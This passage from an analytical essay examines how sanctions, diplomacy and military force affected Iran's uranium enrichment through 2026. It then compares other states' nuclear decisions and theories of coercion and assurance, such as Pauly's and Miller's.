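Iranian officials say the programme is for electricity, medicine and research. They also cite a religious ruling against weapons of mass destruction by Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader from 1989 until his death in 2026. But the IAEA concluded in December 2015 that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 on activities relevant to a nuclear explosive. The work did not get beyond feasibility and scientific studies and certain technical skills. The IAEA (2018) later said that some of it continued after 2003, but not as part of a coordinated effort. The inspectors had no credible sign of such work after 2009.

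In November 2007, American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had halted its weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, mainly because of international pressure. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorised the programme he had suspended, according to *US Intelligence Says Iran Is ‘Not Building a Nuclear Weapon’*.

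UN sanctions began in 2006, so they were not part of the pressure on Iran in 2003. An Iranian opposition group had exposed the unfinished enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and the United States had invaded neighbouring Iraq in March 2003. Iran probably feared an attack, or at least a referral to the Security Council. It kept its enrichment programme, which the NPT allows under inspection but which would also shorten the route to a bomb if a later government wanted one. From 2006 the Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching, so the main test of the later sanctions is what happened to enrichment.

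Natural uranium contains about seven atoms of uranium-235 in every thousand. To reach 3.67 per cent, the limit Iran accepted in 2015, a plant that loses none of the uranium-235 must remove about 809 of the other 993 atoms. It must remove 965 for 20 per cent, 988 for 60 per cent, and 992 for the 90 per cent usually called weapons grade. A stock at 60 per cent therefore needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

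### Sanctions and enrichment in four periods

The figures below are rounded. Oil export figures after 2018 are estimates because many tankers carrying Iranian oil hide their movements. The uranium weights for 2013 and the 2015 agreement are for uranium hexafluoride, which is about two-thirds uranium, while the 2025 weights are for uranium alone.

| Period | Sanctions | Oil exports, barrels a day | Inflation | Centrifuges | Enriched uranium |
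|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 2006 | US bans on trade and investment | About 2.5 million | 10 to 17 per cent in the early 2000s | 164 in the first working cascade | First small amounts, at about 3.5 per cent |
| 2006–13 | UN limits on nuclear goods, arms and some banks; US and EU measures against oil and banking | About 2.5 million in 2011; little more than 1 million in 2013 | Above 40 per cent at its peak in 2013 | About 19,000 installed, roughly half of them running | About 7 tonnes at up to 5 per cent and 200 kg at up to 20 per cent |
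| 2015 agreement, in force from January 2016 to May 2018 | Most nuclear sanctions lifted; US ban on most American trade remains | More than 2 million | About 10 per cent | 5,060 allowed to enrich | No more than 300 kg, at up to 3.67 per cent |
| May 2018 to June 2025 | US sanctions return | Below 500,000 at the lowest; about 1.5 million by 2024 | Mostly 30 to 50 per cent | About 20,000, many of better designs | 9.9 tonnes, including 440.9 kg at up to 60 per cent |

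### American sanctions and a rejected offer

President Clinton banned almost all American trade with Iran in 1995. A 1996 law also set penalties for foreign companies that invested in Iranian oil and gas, but European governments objected, and in 1998 Clinton waived the penalties for the French company Total and its Russian and Malaysian partners. The United States had little trade with Iran left to cut and was unwilling to punish its allies for doing business there.

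It had more success with suppliers. China cancelled the sale of a uranium conversion plant in 1997, although Iran kept the plans and built the plant itself. By then Iran also had centrifuge drawings from A. Q. Khan's network.

In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment, and it let inspectors work under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives them access beyond declared nuclear sites. In March 2005 Iran proposed to resume enrichment with about 3,000 centrifuges under inspection and expand later. The Europeans and the United States wanted Iran to give up enrichment. Iran began ending the suspension that August, and in February 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council.

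Nobody can know whether a deal on 3,000 centrifuges would have lasted. Iran planned to build many more, and its proposal had looser limits than the 2015 agreement. But after ten more years of pressure, the United States accepted 5,060 working centrifuges, so the earlier demand for none did considerable harm.

### How the sanctions reached oil and banks

The Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran in December 2006. Over the next four years, further resolutions added limits on arms, shipping and particular banks, but Russia and China would not support a ban on Iranian oil.

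The United States and the European Union went much further in 2012. Under a American law, foreign banks could be cut off from the American financial system if they handled oil payments through Iran's central bank. A country could protect its banks by significantly cutting its purchases of Iranian oil every 180 days, which gave even buyers that disliked the policy a reason to import less. The EU, which had been buying about a fifth of Iran's oil exports, stopped in July. It also barred European companies, which insured most of the world's tankers, from insuring any that carried Iranian oil.

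From February 2013 another American rule kept much of the remaining oil revenue in accounts in the buyers' countries. Iran could spend it there, or on humanitarian goods, but could not freely bring it home. Iran's losses were therefore larger than the fall in exports alone. The economy shrank by more than 6 per cent in the year to March 2013, and the rial lost more than half its value. Government mismanagement and costly cash payments to households contributed to inflation.

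Over the same seven years Iran went from 164 centrifuges to about 19,000. It opened a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, and in 2010 it began enriching uranium to almost 20 per cent. Sanctions did not stop the programme, but they may have limited the quality of its centrifuges. Export controls made carbon fibre and special steel hard to buy, and most of the machines in 2013 still had an old, inefficient design.

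Even then, Iran faced pressure besides sanctions. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010. Assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, and Israel openly threatened to bomb the enrichment plants.

### The 2015 agreement

Iran signed an interim deal in November 2013 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The same governments concluded the full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, on 14 July 2015.

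Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges. It agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the resulting gas. It shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, took the core out of a reactor that could have made plutonium, and again let inspectors use the Additional Protocol. American officials estimated that the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year.

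Iran received most of the relief in January 2016, after inspectors had confirmed these steps. It could sell oil freely again and use tens of billions of dollars held abroad. Security Council Resolution 2231, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), ended seven earlier resolutions. Its remaining provisions were due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the agreement's formal adoption.

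The resolution also included a mechanism, usually called snapback, for restoring the UN sanctions. If a participant told the Council that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Russia therefore could not use its veto to protect Iran from the sanctions, though it later used its veto to shield North Korea from scrutiny by closing the UN panel of experts.

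Iran had no equivalent protection against the United States. Republicans in Congress opposed the agreement, and President Obama accepted it as a political commitment without asking the Senate to approve a treaty. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators published a letter telling Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such an agreement.

### Which cause mattered most

Supporters of sanctions point out that Iran accepted limits within two years of the oil embargo, after resisting American pressure for decades and UN pressure for six years. This sequence fits Miller's argument that Iran could bear American sanctions but did not expect such a broad coalition to join them.

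The election of Hassan Rouhani as president in June 2013 also mattered. He had led the talks with the Europeans ten years earlier, and he campaigned on repairing the economy and ending Iran's isolation. Sanctions probably helped him win, so the two explanations overlap. His presidency made progress much faster, but American and Iranian officials had been meeting secretly in Oman since 2012, under his hard-line predecessor and with Khamenei's permission.

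Others give most weight to a change in Washington. At a secret meeting in March 2013, three months before Iran's election, American negotiators indicated that they might accept some enrichment in Iran under strict limits. The Bush administration had refused this, and no Iranian president had been willing to give up enrichment entirely. Iran's growing number of centrifuges had probably helped to change American minds, because demanding that it have none looked much less realistic once it had 19,000. On this view, Iran was also putting pressure on the United States while under sanctions.

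The target's calculation shows why it is hard to divide the credit between wider sanctions and a smaller demand. Suppose the whole programme is worth 100 to the target, and giving up any of it carries a risk of 20. The target then loses 120 if it stops completely and 70 if it accepts limits that leave it half the programme. If sanctions do harm worth 30 and the sender's other rewards are worth 20, the target gains 50 by complying, so it refuses both demands. If wider sanctions raise the harm to 60, it gains 80, which is enough for it to accept the limits but not to stop. In this example, neither the wider sanctions nor the smaller demand would have been enough alone.

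Iran had refused to stop enriching even after its oil exports fell by half, which suggests that more sanctions alone would not have produced an agreement. But without the wider sanctions, Iran would probably have had much less reason to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges and ship out most of its uranium. Rouhani's election is the least certain of the three causes, since Khamenei had the final decision and had already allowed the Oman talks.

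### The American withdrawal and enrichment to 60 per cent

Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018. He objected that the limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. His administration then demanded an end to all enrichment, along with major changes in Iran's missile programme and foreign policy. In Jentleson and Whytock's terms, the policy lacked proportionality because the administration was demanding much more than the 2012 sanctions had obtained.

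European governments wanted to save the agreement but could not make their companies risk losing access to American markets. Total left a large Iranian gas project. In May 2019 the United States ended the last exemptions for buyers of Iranian oil, and exports fell further than they had under the EU embargo.

Iran stayed within the limits for a year. It then exceeded them in steps, starting with the size of the stockpile and the level of enrichment in July 2019. By November 2020 its stockpile was about 12 times the size the agreement allowed. After a leading nuclear scientist was assassinated that month, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent, which began in January 2021. In February Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. In April it began enriching to 60 per cent, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

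Iran exceeded the stockpile limit before President Biden's election, while its oil exports were at their lowest. Trump's supporters still argue that the policy needed more time. Exports did recover under Biden, mostly because Chinese refineries bought more, and the largest increases in enrichment came after his election. Similarly severe sanctions helped produce an agreement in 2013–15 but failed to produce a stricter one after 2018. The United States demanded more the second time, and Iran had seen it abandon the first agreement.

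Biden offered to restore the agreement, but the talks of 2021 and 2022 failed. One reason was that Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would withdraw again, which Biden could not give. The two governments also disagreed over other sanctions and over the inspectors' questions about old, undeclared uranium.

The IAEA estimated that Iran's stock of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025 included 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. No other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT has produced and accumulated uranium enriched to that level. NDTV reported Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, as saying that this material could make as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. He added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb.

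### The strikes of 2025 and the return of UN sanctions

Iran had been negotiating with the United States since April 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because Iran had not accounted for uranium and activities at several undeclared sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attack on 22 June and struck Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow.

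Britain, France and Germany started the snapback process on 28 August, seven weeks before their right to do so expired. They offered to delay it if Iran restored inspections, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September, but the European governments did not think this was enough. The Security Council did not pass a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) treats the earlier resolutions as applying again from 28 September.

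Those resolutions again require Iran to suspend all enrichment, which undid the 2015 compromise. Russia and China could not veto the resolutions' return, but they refuse to recognise it. Snapback therefore restored the legal ban but not the coalition that had enforced it before 2015. In 2025, Iran still earned $48 billion from crude oil and condensate, a light form of oil, according to World Israel News' *Iran exports $1 billion in petroleum products despite US naval blockade* (2026).

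The sanctions did not bring the inspectors back either. A report to the IAEA's board in November found that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement, according to the Arms Control Association. Later that month, the board asked for reports on whether Iran was obeying the restored resolutions, and Iran formally ended the agreement the same day.

### War and blockade

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, and Grossi attended to advise on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The war killed Khamenei. According to the news site Solakuti, Gabbard noted his death in written testimony in March but judged that the regime continued to operate.

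Trump justified the attack by citing an "imminent threat". Gabbard's written testimony said that the enrichment programme was "obliterated" in 2025 and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it, according to Arab News' *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds*. She did not read that passage out at the hearing.

The bombing seems to have delayed Iran less than this description suggests. Before June 2025, American agencies estimated that Iran would need nine months to build a weapon, and after the strikes they raised the estimate to a year, according to *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026). The fighting of 2026 did not change the estimate, since most of the new attacks hit conventional forces. The surviving stock of uranium may explain why the estimate rose so little.

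In April a ceasefire began and the United States started a naval blockade of Iran's ports. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that left the details to a final agreement. One option in it was to dilute Iran's enriched uranium inside the country under IAEA supervision, according to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian outlet Tabnak (*متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, 2026). The United States lifted the blockade, but the two governments then fell out over the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war. Trump declared the memorandum dead on 8 July, and the United States resumed the blockade six days later.

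Kpler, which tracks tankers, recorded no Iranian crude exports in September 2026, a first since its monitoring began in 2013. MarineLink's *Visible Crude Loadings Halt, Iran’s Empty Tankers Remain Idle Since September* (2026) reports that satellites found no tanker at the loading terminals on Kharg Island, Iran's main export port, between 18 September and 1 November. Iran may be storing oil on land, loading ships between satellite passes or shutting wells. It has sold about $1 billion of fuel and petrochemicals during the blockade, partly by land and in smaller ships.

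Consumer prices in the month to late November were 91 per cent higher than a year earlier, and food prices more than 110 per cent higher, according to TASR's *Inflácia v Iráne presiahla 90 %*. The rial fell past three million to the dollar. Poorer households lost more because they spend a larger share of their income on food. Ranking households by spending, Lebanon24's *الأزمة المعيشيّة في إيران تتفاقم... التضخم يرتفع 91% وأسعار الغذاء تتجاوز 114%* (2026) puts average inflation over the past year at 89.3 per cent for the second-poorest tenth and 78.4 per cent for the richest.

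### What inspectors can still check

Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost every day. By November 2026 they had access only to the Bushehr nuclear power station, where they worked in June, September and October. They could not say where the uranium enriched to 60 per cent was, or whether Iran still had all of it. They also could not account for about 8.6 tonnes enriched to lower levels. They had lost track of Iran's centrifuge production in February 2021, when Iran closed its workshops to them.

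The IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite pictures of the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. It still does not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant is, or whether the plant contains any nuclear material. In the calculation used for Iraq, *d* is zero at a site that inspectors cannot enter, so inspections cannot lower the estimate of what Iran is hiding there. None of this proves that Iran has diverted uranium to a weapon.

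Iran argues that it cannot allow normal inspections while the United States threatens to bomb the same sites again. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' findings as cover for attacks. The timing gives that accusation some force, since the June 2025 bombing began the day after the board's finding. But Iran has refused access even to sites that the 2025 strikes did not hit, such as the Tehran research reactor. Its safeguards agreement does not let it suspend inspections, and refusing them makes a further attack easier to justify.

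The IAEA board put off reporting Iran's breach to the Security Council at five meetings between June 2025 and June 2026, according to *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026), a joint statement by the UK, France, Germany and the United States. On 9 September 2026 the board voted to report the breach, the first such referral of Iran in 20 years. At that meeting, Iran's ambassador endorsed a joint statement delivered by Russia, which can veto any new Security Council penalty (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). At the board's next meeting, in November, Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

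### The dispute over the uranium

Qatar gave Iran a draft peace plan on 25 October. A senior Iranian official called it unacceptable, but the mediators returned to Tehran five days later, according to Reuters' *Qatari mediators return to Tehran to push for US-Iran deal, official says* (2026). Press reports then described preliminary terms that would send the enriched uranium to a third country and make China and Russia guarantors of the deal. i24NEWS's *Draft US-Iran framework outlines possible transfer of enriched uranium to 3rd country* (2026) attributed these terms to unnamed sources, so Iran may not have accepted any of them.

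In November the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, ruled out sending the uranium abroad but said Iran would negotiate over what happened to it inside the country. The United States wanted a clear plan for eliminating it and a written guarantee that Iran would not resume enrichment, according to the Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Araghchi asked what use an agreement would be if it was "violated two months later and war resumes". On 1 December Qatar said the two governments were still exchanging messages, but The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reported that the talks had been deadlocked for months.

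Iran has not always refused on principle to give up its enriched uranium. It sent most of it to Russia in 2015, when it still had working enrichment plants and could make more. Those plants are now in ruins, so the stockpile is probably its most valuable remaining bargaining chip and its shortest route to a bomb. Iran could not easily get the uranium back after shipping it abroad, while the United States can resume a blockade within days, as it did in July.

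### Why the later years do not test sanctions alone

Sanctions reduce a target's exports by persuading or frightening buyers, banks and insurers, while a naval blockade stops the ships even if the buyers are willing. Iran still sold $48 billion of oil in 2025 under American sanctions, but the blockade reduced its crude exports to nothing within months. Because the blockade caused that collapse, it is little evidence of how much sanctions can achieve without a navy.

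The causes of Iran's economic losses are just as mixed. Annual inflation was already about 40 per cent before the war. Bombing, the blockade, the fighting around Hormuz and the sanctions have all added to it since, and nobody has separated their effects.

Military force makes refusal more painful for Iran, but it could also make an agreement harder to accept. The United States and Israel attacked Iran twice during negotiations, which raises R, the risk of giving up the programme, and lowers *p*, Iran's estimate of the chance that it will receive what the sender promises. The attacks may also have raised V, if Iranian leaders now believe that a finished bomb would have prevented them.

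If Iran surrenders its uranium in 2027, Pape would credit force, while Hufbauer and colleagues could still give sanctions part of the credit. If it refuses, a defender of sanctions could argue that the bombing destroyed the trust a settlement needed. The years before June 2025 are better evidence about sanctions, despite the sabotage and assassinations. In those years, Iran accepted limits when wide sanctions were combined with permission to enrich, and exceeded those limits after the United States withdrew sanctions relief.

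## Which conditions separated the states that gave up from those that did not

No single condition separates the two groups. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early, under pressure from the United States, which also protected them. South Africa dismantled finished bombs after its fear of invasion had eased, Iraq disarmed after losing a war, and Libya surrendered a programme that had produced very little. India and Pakistan each had a hostile neighbour and no American guarantee against it, while North Korea's main enemy was the United States, which was also imposing the sanctions. Iran belongs in both groups, since it accepted limits in 2015 and began to exceed them in 2019.

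### The cases side by side

The entries for dependence and threat are judgements based on the case histories. The years run from the first serious pressure to the decision to give way, or to a weapons test for states that kept their weapons. For Iran after 2018, they run to the Israeli attack of June 2025.

| Case | Dependence on the sender | Perceived threat | Programme when pressure began | Coalition | Offer | Years | Result |
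|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | High: troops, loans, reactors | High, from North Korea | Weapons research; reprocessing plant on order | US, with Canada | Continued alliance | 1 | Gave up the plant, then the programme |
| Taiwan | High: arms, reactors, fuel | High, from China | Research reactor; small-scale reprocessing work | US | Continued arms and nuclear supplies | 1, then 11 more | Stopped in 1977, resumed, stopped again in 1988 |
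| South Africa | Moderate: nuclear fuel, later foreign credit | High until 1988, from Soviet-backed forces | Device approved; enrichment plant not yet producing | US and France on nuclear supply; many states on apartheid | Nuclear fuel, but no relief from apartheid sanctions | 14 | Built six bombs, then dismantled them |
| Iraq | High: oil sales and imports | High, from Iran and the US | Enrichment and early weapon design | Almost every state, after a war | Oil sales once all disarmament was complete | Under 1 | Ended the nuclear programme; sanctions stayed until 2003 |
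| Libya | Low in trade, but it needed American oil technology | High at times, from the US | Almost nothing working | US; UN from 1992 to 1999; Britain in the final talks | End of US sanctions; normal relations | 21 | Gave up the programme |
| India | Low | Moderate, from China and Pakistan | One device already tested | US and Canada; G-8 in 1998 | Little before 1998 | 24 | Kept its weapons |
| Pakistan | High: aid, later IMF credit | High, from India | French plant on order; enrichment just starting | US, with weak European support; G-8 in 1998 | Aid and aircraft; no firm guarantee against India | 21 | Kept its weapons |
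| North Korea | Very low on the US, very high on China | High, from the US and South Korea | Working reactor; some separated plutonium | US and allies, later the whole UN on paper | Fuel oil, reactors and sanctions relief, much of it late | 13 | Built an arsenal |
| Iran, 2006–15 | Low on the US, high on oil buyers and banks | High, from the US and Israel | First small cascade | US, EU and UN | Relief, with limited enrichment allowed | 9 | Accepted limits |
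| Iran, 2018–25 | As before, but China kept buying oil | High, from the US and Israel | Enrichment within the 2015 limits | Mainly the US | Relief for ending enrichment; under Biden, a return to the 2015 agreement | 7 | Exceeded the limits |

The size of the coalition explains less than one might expect. Broad coalitions sanctioned both Iraq and North Korea, but only Iraq gave up its weapons program. South Korea gave up its program under pressure that came mostly from the United States.

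### Testing the conditions in pairs

Taiwan and North Korea both faced a much stronger enemy with nuclear weapons, but Taiwan had more to lose from defying the United States. It got its arms, reactors and reactor fuel from the United States, and in 1977 it stopped reprocessing after little more than warnings. North Korea got almost nothing from the United States, so the United States had little to withdraw. North Korea depended on China, but China would not press it hard enough to risk its collapse. A target's dependence helps a coalition only if the member it depends on is willing to threaten or cut off support.

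High economic dependence made compliance more likely but did not guarantee it. Pakistan is the main counterexample. It tested a nuclear weapon in 1998 even though it needed IMF credit to avoid default and American law made the penalties for a test automatic. Libya is an exception in the other direction, since it gave in after living without most American trade for two decades.

Perceived threat better explains Pakistan's refusal. In May 1998 Pakistan was asked only to refrain from testing, but India had just tested five devices. South Africa decided in 1989 to destroy an existing arsenal, after Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola. While the Angolan war lasted, South Africa had kept building bombs despite sanctions.

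South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes while their enemies were still dangerous. Gaddafi expanded his in 1995 and gave it up in 2003, when he had more reason to fear an American attack. The source of the threat seems to matter as well as its severity. A state imposing sanctions can make a bomb less necessary by protecting the target, as the United States did for South Korea. If that state is itself the enemy, it can only promise not to attack, and the target has to decide whether to believe it.

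Libya and North Korea had similar reasons to distrust the United States, but their programmes were at different stages. Libya gave up centrifuge parts that it had never assembled into a working plant. North Korea had tested six nuclear devices by the 2019 Hanoi summit, where it offered to dismantle one site. A finished weapon is worth more to a government than an unfinished one, and it also deters an attack that a state imposing sanctions might otherwise threaten.

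How advanced a weapons program was when the government decided whether to give it up matters more than how advanced it was when pressure began. Pakistan had no fissile material in 1977, and Libya had none when the United States embargoed its oil in 1982, but only Libya gave up. An advanced program is also partly a result of failed pressure, because a government that resists long enough may end up with a bomb. South Africa is the only state to have dismantled an arsenal it had built, so finished weapons make disarmament unlikely but not impossible.

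Comparing Iran before and after 2018 helps show whether limited demands matter, because the country, its supreme leader and the main state imposing sanctions stayed the same. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program when the United States allowed some enrichment, and exceeded them when the United States demanded that it stop enriching entirely. However, fewer countries supported the sanctions by then, and the failure of Biden's offer to restore the 2015 agreement suggests that the loss of trust also mattered.

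Large demands have also succeeded, as when Libya gave up its entire programme. A small demand can succeed without achieving much. Pakistan held off testing for 19 years after American officials narrowed their aims in 1979, but it built the means to make weapons in the meantime.

### Theories of nuclear restraint

Etel Solingen, in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994), explains nuclear restraint by looking at which groups keep a government in power. Leaders whose supporters depend on exports and foreign investment have reason to avoid a weapons programme, because it would frighten off foreign partners. Leaders who rely on protected industries or the armed forces have less to lose and may gain from a quarrel with the outside world. This fits Libya well, because officials who wanted foreign investment gained influence there before the deal. It does not explain why South Korea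 and Taiwan started secret programmes while building export economies, or why India tested in 1998 while opening its economy.

Sanctions can also change which groups hold power. Manara Magazine (2026) cites research finding that sustained American sanctions strengthened Iranian groups opposed to concessions. If so, sanctions partly shape the ruling coalition, which in turn affects how the government responds to them.

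Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Nuclear Politics* (2017) that a state builds the bomb only if it faces a serious threat that no ally fully covers, and only if its enemies cannot stop it by attacking first. To meet the second condition, the state must be strong itself or have a powerful ally. Pakistan fits closely, because the United States armed it in the 1980s without guaranteeing its safety against India. This security-based theory explains Iran less well, because Iran accepted limits in 2015 and broke them in 2019 while its main enemies stayed the same. The theory can explain why South Africa no longer needed its bombs, but it is weaker at explaining why South Africa destroyed them.

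Jacques Hymans's *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) argues that most leaders are unwilling to take a step as drastic as building the bomb, and that those who take it combine fear of an enemy with intense national pride. His *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) adds that rulers who interfere with their scientists get slow and wasteful programmes. Libya's failures fit this account, as does South Africa's change of leader from P. W. Botha to de Klerk. But Gaddafi both sought the bomb and gave it up, Pakistan's programme survived several changes of leader, and North Korea has built about 60 warheads under one of the world's most personal dictatorships.

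Miller's theory of dependence is the most useful of the four for judging sanctions, because it focuses on what the sender can do. Jayita Sarkar, in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, thinks it resembles Solingen's theory, since both expect governments with strong foreign ties to hold back. But Miller specifically counts ties to the sender, including troops and military aid, and those ties led South Korea to give up its program.

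Pakistan's 1998 test is also a problem for Miller's argument, because the penalties were certain by then. He claims only that dependence and a believable threat make a weapons programme less likely "all else being equal". That qualification is fair, but it leaves open how much danger from a neighbour would outweigh the dependence and the threat.

### Why a threat can be believed and still fail

Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, asks why governments defy threats they believe. He first addressed the question through the Iranian case in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), then extended his argument to South Africa, Iraq and Libya in *The Art of Coercion* (2025), whose chapters include *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* and *They Will Laugh at Us*. The book's introduction, *When Do Threats Work?*, cites estimates that American threats of all kinds have succeeded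 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on how researchers count, which is low for such a powerful country.

Pauly's argument has four steps:

1. A threat works only if the target expects punishment for refusing and expects to escape it by complying.
2. A sender may still punish a target that has complied, and the target knows this.
3. The things that make a sender's threat more believable tend to make its promise to stop less believable.
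4. More pressure can therefore make a target less willing to comply, even if it believes every threat.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining under threat, pointed out that "Stop or I'll shoot" works only if the person thinks that stopping will prevent the shot. The book chapter *The Assurance Dilemma* gives an example of a threat without that assurance. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a senior American official was asked what Iran should learn from the war, and he replied, "Take a number." Iran could not tell from this how to avoid attack.

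On the second step, Pauly gives several reasons why punishment might continue even after the target complies. The sender may have wanted war or the target's collapse all along. It may have tied several demands to one punishment, so that meeting one of them brings no relief. South African leaders believed this was true of the demands to end apartheid and give up the bomb. Another government or a legislature may keep punishing the target after the main sender is satisfied. And a confession may reveal so much that the sender raises its demands.

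Events outside the bargain can have the same effect. In 2023 the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil money in return for the release of five American detainees. Iran freed them, and the money moved to Qatar. Then Hamas, a Palestinian group that Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had used any of it.

A stronger sender makes a more believable threat, but the target is less able to hold it to its promises afterwards. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro, likewise argues that the credibility of a sender's promises depends on its power and its reputation for restraint. A larger coalition can do more harm, but it contains more governments that might refuse to lift sanctions. A law that allows no waiver, like the American penalties for a nuclear test,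 also makes it harder to promise relief.

Sanctions make the problem worse because they are usually in force during the talks. The sender has to lift them to keep its promise, often with the consent of people who oppose the deal, whereas a sender that has threatened to bomb can keep its promise by not attacking.

The target's calculation can show how the fourth step follows. A government complies when *p* × (S + O) is greater than V + R, where *p* is the chance that relief will follow. Suppose the offer, O, is worth 20 and V + R is 56. Suppose also that *p* is 1 when the harm, S, is zero and falls by five percentage points for each extra 10 units of harm, so *p* = 1 − S/200. With harm of 40, *p* × (S + O) is 48 and the target refuses. With harm of 90 it is 60.5 and the target complies. With harm of 140 it is 48 again and the target refuses. In this invented example, sanctions work only if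 the harm is between 60 and 120. Nobody has measured how fast trust falls, so the example shows that harsher sanctions can backfire, but not at what level of harm they will.

Pauly has good evidence for the argument in the case of Iraq, because he could use recordings of Saddam's meetings. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

He also finds that senders can reduce the problem by attaching a separate punishment to each demand, keeping allies and domestic opponents from wrecking a deal, and showing the target that they already know what it would confess. In August 1977 the American ambassador showed South Africa's foreign minister 10 to 12 photographs of the Kalahari test site. President Carter wrote on a memo that the South Africans could lie about what the site was for, as long as there was no test. South Africa cancelled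 the test but continued its weapons programme.

Before the 2015 agreement with Iran, the Obama administration separated the nuclear dispute from those over missiles and foreign policy. Iran also secured the separation of certain sanctions that had covered more than one issue. Pauly adds that Iran began serious talks only after the danger of an independent Israeli attack had faded, which is hard to explain by threats alone. But the oil sanctions were harshest in those years, so greater pressure is still a plausible part of the explanation.

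Pauly counts 15 successes in 21 attempts to force concessions from a nuclear programme, or 71 per cent. Miller counts three in 22. The gap comes mainly from how they define success. Pauly counts any nuclear concession, even a temporary one, such as closing a plant or admitting inspectors, so North Korea's 1994 freeze would qualify, although the country later built an arsenal. Pauly also includes military threats as well as sanctions. Miller's figure is therefore the better guide to whether sanctions can end a programme, while Pauly's is more useful for judging whether pressure can win any concession.

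The assurance argument does not explain every case. Pauly's four detailed cases are all countries that were not American allies. With Pakistan in the 1980s, the problem was a weak threat rather than weak assurance, because Pakistan had little reason to fear that the United States would cut off aid during the Afghan war. Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003 without any American attempt to reassure it. Pauly replies that Iran made only a partial concession, and that a government will accept more risk of betrayal when the threatened harm is severe. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, since a severe enough threat can always explain why a target gave way with little assurance.

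A state can still accept new promises after earlier ones have been broken. Iran signed the 2015 agreement four years after NATO helped to overthrow Gaddafi, and it signed a memorandum with Washington in June 2026, after the United States had left the 2015 agreement. Manara Magazine therefore overstates the damage when it argues that the American withdrawal left any further assurance to Iran without value. The memorandum collapsed within weeks, however, which will probably make the next promise harder to believe.

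Miller took a similar view of assurance in his 2019 CNAS commentary. He wanted presidents to consult Congress earlier and give it a chance to vote against an agreement, so that fewer members would try to undo it later. He also suggested offering government export credits to make sanctions relief worth having, and putting the nuclear dispute ahead of others, even if that meant lifting some sanctions imposed for other reasons.

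*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly's concluding chapter, finds that the American sanctions system is much better at imposing penalties than at lifting them. From 2009 to 2019 the Treasury added twice as many people, companies, ships and aircraft to its sanctions lists as it removed. Pauly proposes creating a separate office for sanctions relief and putting expiry dates on new sanctions. These dates would reassure a target that wants to comply, but they would also encourage a stubborn one to wait for the sanctions to expire.

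### Whether inducements work like sanctions

If assurance matters so much, a sender might do better to offer inducements. Andrew Coe raised this in his review of Miller's *Stopping the Bomb*, which he read as arguing that inducements are less effective than sanctions. Coe replied that both make a weapons programme less attractive relative to going without one, so if sanctions work when they are believable and severe, inducements should work when they are believable and generous.

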